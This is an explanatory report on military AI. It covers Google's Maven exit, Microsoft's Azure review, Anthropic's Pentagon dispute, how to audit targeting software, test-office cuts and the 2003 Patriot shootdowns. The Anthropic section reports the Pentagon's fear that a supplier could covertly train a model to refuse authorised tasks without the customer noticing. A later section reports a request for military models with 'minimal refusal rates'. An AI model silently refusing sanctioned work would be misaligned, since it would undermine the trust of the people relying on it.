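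### Google leaves Maven and returns to defence work

In 2017 the Pentagon hired Google and other companies for Project Maven, which at the time used AI to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Many Google employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. Thousands signed a letter telling the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

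Google had no ethics board for military work, so the pressure came from staff. The company announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 but dissolved it about a week later, before the council had met, after protests over some of its members.

Leaving Maven changed Google's business but did not stop the project. Other companies took over the work, and Maven became the Pentagon's main targeting software. Google also kept some ties to the Pentagon, and in 2022 it won a share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

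In February 2025 Google deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Five months later the Pentagon chose Google, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to develop AI agents for military use.

### What Microsoft learned from its own records

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The unit had collected millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Some of the journalists' sources said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes.

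Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It conceded, however, that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review.

The reviewers examined Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and staff messages because the company's privacy commitments ruled out opening the customer's files. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses, where it is, and what help the customer asks for. The records here supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

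On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. He cited Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians. This is the clearest case of a company review changing what an armed force could do with a product, though the Israeli military as a whole remained a customer.

The case also shows how much a supplier can miss. Microsoft could use its business records to confirm a suspicion, but the suspicion came from journalists with sources inside the unit, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft did not have. By the time the company acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. A supplier would know even less if a customer ran the software on its own classified network, because usage records might never reach the supplier.

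### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Pentagon, which later cleared Claude for classified systems. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

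Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, after US forces reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

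Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation intended to keep compromised products out of government systems. He made the formal finding on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either.

The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal, or in using AI for weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding which operations were acceptable, because officers could not plan around software if its maker might dispute a use halfway through a mission. The department also feared that Anthropic would enforce its views through the model itself. Unlike a missile, an AI model can change after delivery as the company releases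 new versions, and the company could train one to refuse certain tasks without the customer noticing until the tasks came up. This could happen even if Anthropic acted in good faith, because the two sides could disagree about what the contract allowed.

Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He said they might one day prove vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Toh and Ayoub note, for example, that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers. An AI model could combine many such purchases into a detailed picture of someone's life, perhaps without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law would not necessarily prevent mass surveillance.

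The Pentagon's assurance on weapons was also weaker than it sounded. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic's ban was stricter than US policy. If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, accepting the ban would have had little effect at the time, but the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's permission if those plans changed.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. It announced similar limits, but its contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes. The contract barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. That clause may exclude very little, given what the directive permits. OpenAI relied partly on other safeguards, such as running the models on its own cloud and keeping its engineers involved. After criticism, OpenAI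 and the Pentagon added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

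The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block work it considered authorised and necessary. He did not have to find that Anthropic had done so.

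The appeals court's ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and keeping it out of defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By refusing, the company kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer. There is no public evidence that its limits stopped a particular military operation.

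### What the company limits leave out

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's work on geopolitics, and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey think the dispute was about the wrong thing. In *Testing the Limits*, they argue that bans on fully autonomous weapons set "a remarkably low bar" and draw attention away from decision-support software, which the same companies already sell.

In the invented warehouse example, Anthropic's terms would allow Claude to read the intercepted calls, conclude that the building is a depot, rank it above forty others and recommend two bombs for Wednesday night. An officer could then approve the strike after twenty seconds. The ban would apply only if nobody approved the strike, so it doesn't cover the earlier staff work, which makes up most of targeting. The surveillance ban is also narrow because it protects only Americans, so Unit 8200's recordings of Palestinians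 would not have violated it.

The use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran supports the criticism. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. AI helped generate and rank the targets, and Claude was one of the tools in the Maven targeting system. This did not require Anthropic to give up its limits, because people formally approved the strikes.

A company has some good reasons to draw the line where Anthropic did. It is fairly clear what counts as a person approving a strike, but not what counts as thinking hard enough about it, and a supplier cannot watch a classified operations room to check. A ban on all help with targeting would also exclude software that spots a school next to a barracks. A limit can still cover supporting software if it prohibits an activity regardless of how automated it is. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians does this, though the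 company learned that such surveillance was taking place only from a newspaper.

Shoker and Dorsey would rather have governments prove, before deploying a system, that it can operate within the law of war. They want tests that cover the model, its data and screens, the people using it, the chain of command and the pace of work together. AI companies mostly test the model alone in calm conditions, and the tests for whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war. For decision-support systems, a supplier's test results might therefore protect more people than another ban.

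### Suppliers or governments

The Pentagon's position is hard to fault as a general principle. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and an army that accepted every supplier's conditions would have to fight under different rules depending on which software it was using. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) presents the September ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

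That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that states its terms openly. The two court rulings, taken together, reach roughly the same position. The argument also depends on the government having adequate rules of its own, but the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to rely on Directive 3000.09 a few months before the White House ordered a rewrite of it.

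Company limits are no more stable. Google's promises lasted less than seven years, and when a company refuses a contract, a competitor can usually take it over. Suppliers also do not always favour restraint. Toh and Ayoub describe industry leaders gaining influence over how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees the technology they sell. They also quote Palantir's chief technology officer blaming excessive regulation for the West's failure to deter China.

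Suppliers have information that governments need. Because so much of the software is proprietary, Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it would need to check how well a system performs. A government without that data can forbid a supplier to set limits, but it will struggle to set sensible limits itself.

Britain sees the problem differently because it depends on American technology. Cole and Wilkinson report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" under foreign control. An American company or the American government might be able to turn off part of the Digital Targeting Web, whatever rules British ministers set for it.

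## Testing and auditing of targeting software in the Pentagon

Someone has to find out how often military AI software is wrong, whether a company or a government sets the limits on its use. Calculating the error rate is simple, but it requires data that the Pentagon rarely publishes. The department has an office that oversees weapons tests, and inspectors general who can examine its programmes. In 2025 the department ordered the testing office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. The inspectors' 2026 evaluation of Maven is secret.

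### How to audit a target detector

Suppose an army wants to buy software that finds rocket launchers in drone video. The software draws a box around each suspected launcher and gives the box a score. An analyst looks at every box that scores above a threshold.

Auditors need a claim that a test could disprove. "Ninety percent accurate" is too vague, because it could mean that the software finds 90 percent of the launchers or that 90 percent of the objects it flags are launchers. A better claim would be that, in daylight video of farmland, the software finds at least 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags no more than 5 percent of other objects.

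As with the ammunition depots, most of the flags can be wrong when real targets are rare, even if the software meets this standard. Suppose the drones film 10,000 objects, of which 2 percent are launchers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other objects | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All objects | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27 percent) are correct, so an analyst who approved every flag would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

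A seller could still truthfully call this software 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent. Engineers can raise the share of correct flags more by reducing false alarms than by finding more launchers. Finding 99 percent of the launchers instead of 90 would raise the share only to 29 percent, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other objects instead of 5 would raise it to 65 percent. Raising the threshold for flagging an object usually reduces false alarms but misses more launchers, so auditors have to test the software at the threshold that troops will use.

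Testers also need to know who filmed the training video, where, and who labelled the vehicles in it. If analysts labelled them by looking at the same video, the test measures agreement with those analysts, who may have been wrong. Footage from an exercise gives more reliable labels, because someone knows what each vehicle was. None of the test footage should come from the recordings used for training, because software can do very well on scenes it was trained on.

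Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that training data for targeting software consists largely of combat and lawful targets, and that protective emblems such as the red cross and red crescent appear to be absent or treated as background noise. This matters because software can mistake aid workers for soldiers when they travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, use radios heavily and talk to armed groups. According to the article, the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether it does.

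The article proposes a pass/fail test, in which software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. The article concedes that an enemy could respond by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, but points out that this crime would not end the attacker's duty to protect civilians. The test would restrict only the software's recommendations, so a commander with other evidence could still order a strike on such a truck.

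The test footage should match the place where troops will use the software, including the civilians who live and work there. Just Security's article proposes that regional commanders sign a statement before deployment that the software works in their area, given the civilians and aid groups there. Its example is a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker, who had loaded water jugs into a car, and nine other civilians. The article suggests that software may have matched the scene to old patterns of car bombs, but says it is impossible to know how the target was selected.

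The proportion of targets in a test has to be realistic too. If half of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones. Ninety-five percent of its flags would be right, compared with 27 percent in the field.

### How many trials are enough

An audit can check only a sample. Suppose auditors investigate 300 flags picked at random and find that 270, or 90 percent, are right. The true figure for all flags may differ, because luck affects which ones end up in the sample. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of about 87 to 93 percent. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true figure. Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, after a sample check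 with a similar result.

The range is much wider for any single condition. If 30 of the 300 flags came from night video and 27 of them were right, the rate is still 90 percent, but the range is roughly 74 to 97 percent. The software's night flags might almost always be right, or they might be wrong a quarter of the time. Auditors who want separate figures for night, snow and smoke need a large sample of each, and halving a margin of error takes four times as many cases. A sample of flags also can't be used to estimate how many launchers the software missed, because someone has to search the footage it did not flag to find those.

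Testing for rare failures takes even more trials. Suppose the army wants to be confident that the software flags a marked ambulance as a launcher less than once in 1,000 times. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in *n* trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. The auditors therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the software fails once, they need more than 4,700 trials in total.

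These trials have to be separate. Three thousand frames of one ambulance driving down one road are closer to a single trial, because whatever confuses the software in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Even if the software passed, the risk of failure would not be negligible. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 13 failures over the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck early in the war with Iran.

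### After the software is in use

Tests before fielding can't show what operators will do with the software's output. To learn that, auditors need a record of everything the software flags, including the software version, the score, what the operator saw, how long the operator looked and what they decided. Auditors can then compare those decisions with what troops found or later images showed.

The comparison is essential because operators who accept 99 percent of flags may have very good software, or they may have stopped checking. If the detector in the table was right 27 percent of the time and operators accepted nearly every flag, they caught almost none of its errors. Auditors should also follow up some of the flags that operators rejected, since a careless rejection can leave a real launcher free to fire.

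Just Security's article recommends that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting software played a part in harming civilians, even if it only supported a human decision. Disclosure would first require investigating those incidents, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who worked on civilian harm.

After an update, three thousand trials of the old version without an error are only indirect evidence about the new one. Auditors can keep a set of footage hidden from the engineers and run every new version on it. They need to add fresh footage from time to time, because engineers who keep seeing the scores will gradually adjust the software to suit the test. Recorded video makes this repeated testing practical, but a unit that receives weekly updates cannot hold thousands of live trials each week.

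### Maven's published accuracy

AI experts had advised the Pentagon to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Project Maven began with sorting drone video, which seemed to fit. The team sent its first product to the Middle East in December 2017. After a week it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

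The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. In bad conditions such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. By then the US military was using Maven to follow the war in Ukraine, which the corps's commander described as "our laboratory". The Kyiv Independent summarised Bloomberg as saying that the technology was improving but still had a long way to go.

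The 80 and 60 percent figures come from different wars, with different sensors and objects, so the drop does not mean that Maven got worse. Neither figure came with a false-alarm rate or a sample size, so outsiders cannot work out how many of Maven's flags were right. The comparison with analysts also leaves out speed. Software that recognises 60 percent of tanks could still be very useful if it searches images that no analyst would have had time to open. The figure for bad weather is more practical, since a commander can use it to decide when to stop relying on the software.

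These figures are out of date. Image recognition has improved since 2024, and the Pentagon has added language models to Maven. Those models do a different job from spotting tanks, so they need different tests. No newer accuracy figures for Maven appear to be public.

### The cuts at the test office

The armed services mostly test their own weapons. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees those tests and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests.

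On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to give up any work that was redundant or not required by law. Military Times reports that he cut it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. By September 2025 the number of posts had risen to 45.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the cuts on 30 June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programmes on its list. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The office also had trouble accessing test data for about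 two months after the contractor stopped work, and the loss of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified work.

The list had shrunk from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The job cuts do not explain all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The workload still grew, from about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts to almost four afterwards, not counting military staff.

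The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though it created new units for cyber and space. In February 2026 the office covered only 15 of about 110 programmes using the "middle tier of acquisition", a shortcut for fielding new equipment quickly, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use the shortcut to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee these programmes and classified ones. New targeting software could easily belong to either group.

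Hegseth has defended taking more risk in general. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that troops may be safer with an imperfect new weapon than with none. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts.

His argument applies better to trucks than to target-detection software. Soldiers notice and complain when a truck breaks down. If software labels a tractor as a rocket launcher and a missile destroys it, the crew may record a successful strike and never learn of the mistake. Because troops can miss such errors, more of the checking has to happen before they use the software.

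The public can also see less of the office's work. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The law requires an unclassified version of each report. The lawmakers added that the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 GAO report on weapons testing.

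### The inspector general's look at Maven

The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven more directly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, took operational control of the project in 2022. The two agencies' inspectors general later opened a joint evaluation. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop for *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration* that the Pentagon's office had started it on its own initiative. According to the announcement memo, quoted by MeriTalk, the objective was to assess how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its operations and "fielded the technology to DoD mission areas".

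The *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* was finished in February 2026. The report is classified, and the Pentagon inspector general's office (the DoD OIG, or Department of War OIG under its newer name) has released no redacted version. The report's public entry lists one recommendation, which is still open. The recommendation's text is classified, and the entry does not mark it as significant.

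That single recommendation could mean that the inspectors found little wrong, or that they found one large problem. It is also unclear from the stated objective whether they measured error rates, because an agency can integrate software well, with trained staff and reliable connections, without checking how often it mistakes a tractor for a launcher.

The Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a notice dated 29 June, announces a review of the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports. One is the Maven evaluation. The others cover language technology in the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon's AI office and, in two cases, quantum technologies. The inspectors will visit the NGA, among other offices, and may change their objective as they go. The notice does not promise a new test of Maven, and under the current objective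 the inspectors could establish without one that the NGA has carried out the Maven recommendation.

### What auditors can do in secret

Hardly anyone is allowed to read the results of an audit of targeting software, so outsiders cannot check its methods and voters cannot learn that a system failed. This can make the audit seem worthless, but there is a good reason for the secrecy. An enemy who knows that Maven struggles in snow can move tanks when it snows.

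But an audit can lead to changes in a system even if the public never reads the audit. The Inspector General Act gives the Pentagon's inspector general access to the staff and materials the office considers necessary, and the follow-up notice invokes that power. Inspectors with security clearances could run the detector on hidden footage, draw a random sample of flags and read the operators' logs. They can make recommendations and keep them open until the department acts. Members of Congress with access can read the classified findings and withhold money.

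Inspectors can also report obstruction publicly. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) has headings for information or assistance that officials refused to provide and for attempts to interfere with the inspector's independence. GAO, which is outside the Pentagon, published detailed figures on the test office, even though much of that office's work is classified.

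The law lets the defence secretary block the Pentagon inspector general's work on some sensitive matters, including operational plans and intelligence, though Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. The quality of a secret audit depends on the auditors' independence, and outsiders have few other ways to judge it.

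The Pentagon could publish more about its tests of targeting software without helping an enemy. It could disclose how many trials the auditors ran, whether they tested the software in the region where troops use it, whether the software met a threshold set beforehand, and when they last repeated the test. These details would not reveal which camouflage works against the software. The public does not know whether anyone has tested Maven in this way.

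### The White House accord

The companies that make the models are also about to begin audits. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

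The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord also does not define who may do the work or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, rightly warns in *Schellman CEO* that a company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the report leaves out major risks.

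The audits will probably only partly cover military models. The Pentagon buys models from several of the signatories, so an auditor who examines how OpenAI trains and monitors a model may learn something about the version it sells to the armed forces. The risks listed in Mascellino's summary are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. An auditor could check all of these without testing whether a model can distinguish a depot from a school.

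The military version of a model may also differ from the public one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If engineers change how often a model refuses, testing the public version won't show how the military version will respond to a dangerous request. An auditor would need access to the modified model, and probably a security clearance to see it in use.

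The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Four of them, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the accord, but Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection did not. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, did not sign either. Anthropic did, so an outside auditor should soon be examining the controls on Claude while the Pentagon is removing the model.

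The government also reviews some advanced models itself, under a separate voluntary framework. These reviews might bring the checks closer to military use, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the benchmarks for that decision may be classified.

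Shoker and Dorsey want a test of the whole targeting system, which neither arrangement replaces. A model that passes every check at the company that made it can still produce bad recommendations in Maven if the satellite image is a month old or the map has the wrong label. The company's auditor would have no reason to see that image or map, but the Pentagon's testers and inspectors could examine them if they had the staff.

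## The Patriot missile errors of 2003

A person supervising an automatic weapon may have less than a minute to notice a mistake. Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track, classify and fire at incoming missiles by itself while a crew watches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody died.

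Investigators know more about these failures than about almost any others involving a weapon with a human on the loop. The Royal Air Force and the US Army held inquiries, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defence, reviewed Patriot's performance. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, then spent years studying its crews.

### What the crew saw and could stop

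A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two people run the air battle from screens. The computer follows each object the radar detects and calls it a "track". It classifies the track by how the object flies and by whether it replies to an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The crew then sees a symbol for that class, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

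*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Between the chance to stop the launch and the chance to abort the missile, the crew has few ways to influence an automatic engagement.

Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles such as Iraq's Scuds arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley thinks the Army trusted the automatic mode far too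 much after the war. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the identification signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen instantly.

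The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on models from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. An encrypted (Mode 4) reply from the transponder would have prevented the shot.

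All coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted signal called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had little idea what else was flying nearby.

The inquiry concluded that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the sequence, but even a minute is little time to check a track by radio relay. Doing nothing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic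 threats and included little on how to recognise false alarms.

How much the crew did to launch the missile is not entirely clear. The British summary describes them as launching it and does not mention the firing mode, while Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. Whether the system was in automatic mode may have mattered little that night, because an officer who had to approve the shot would have seen the same symbol and the same missing reply.

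The crew also broke no rules. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Britain took more than a year to publish its findings. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes some of the delay to difficulty getting American technical data in a format British systems could use.

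### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

Pilots were still worried. Lieutenant Nathan White, a carrier-based F/A-18 pilot, described the dangers over Iraq in his last email home, and UPI (2003) reported that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns. A Patriot missile killed him near Karbala on 2 April.

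This time the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, whereas in the earlier error the computer had mistaken an aircraft's flight path for a missile's. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target, found no ballistic missile, and hit White's jet instead.

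According to Central Command's summary, however, as quoted in a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles after concluding that the detection was accurate and that the detected missile threatened US forces. The crews believed that they were all tracking the same hostile missile. If so, their agreement was poor evidence that the missile was real, because interference between the radars had probably created the track.

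The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough information to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone. If Hawley's account of the order is right, the standby rule had added a human check that one misunderstood sentence could remove. The rule had also made "ready" mean permission to fire, because a ready launcher would fire in automatic mode.

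The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. The units launched no more missiles in that war.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

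Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two losses amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties. But American units made only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. As in the rocket-launcher example, real targets were so rare that a low error rate still produced a large share of mistaken engagements. The board calculated that the 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur.

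The board identified three main weaknesses. Mode 4 identification had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board wanted operators to have more control.

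### How supervisors lose the skill to intervene

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that crews mostly can't, and that even an alert crew may lack the skill to override the system.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) calls the problem a Catch-22. Engineers automate a task because they think a computer will do it better than a person, then leave a person in place to correct the computer. The person gets less practice because the machine does the routine work. The remaining decisions are unusual ones, such as what to do about a missile track that appears from nowhere, and they require more expertise. When something goes wrong, the operator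 is slow to notice and has to work out the situation from the beginning.

Simulators are of limited help because trainers struggle to reproduce extreme situations. Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that a beginner needs 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert at a complex job. Even 5,000 hours would take about two years of full-time work under a coach. The Army tended to move people out of Patriot control vans before they became proficient.

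The two shootdowns support only part of this argument, because they show automation bias but not that these operators had once been good at overruling the computer. Hawley's evidence suggests that many never had the chance to learn. After 1991 the Army shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews, and its board of inquiry criticised the reliance on "rote drills". Hawley cites airline pilots who depend heavily on autopilots as an example of skill fading through disuse. To prevent both problems, an army has to train its supervisors properly at the start and then keep giving them difficult decisions.

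*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the way the Pentagon buys software. Operators usually try a system only when it is nearly finished and a redesign would cost too much. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the trainers did not warn crews about it. According to the study, more experienced operators probably would not have made much difference with so little time and information.

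This seems right about the Tornado, given the missing codes and poor communications. It is less convincing about the F/A-18, because a tactical director who knew which mode the batteries were in could have kept the launchers on standby. Hawley largely accepts the point about procurement and warns against blaming the crews too much.

### What changed, and whether it worked

The British inquiry led to recommendations for aircraft and planning. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and an identification check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off. The ministry reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

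The US Army added a setting called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011), which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. With it, crews no longer have to put launchers on standby to prevent automatic fire. The Army also added checks to the chain of command, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them how to question the computer's classification of a track.

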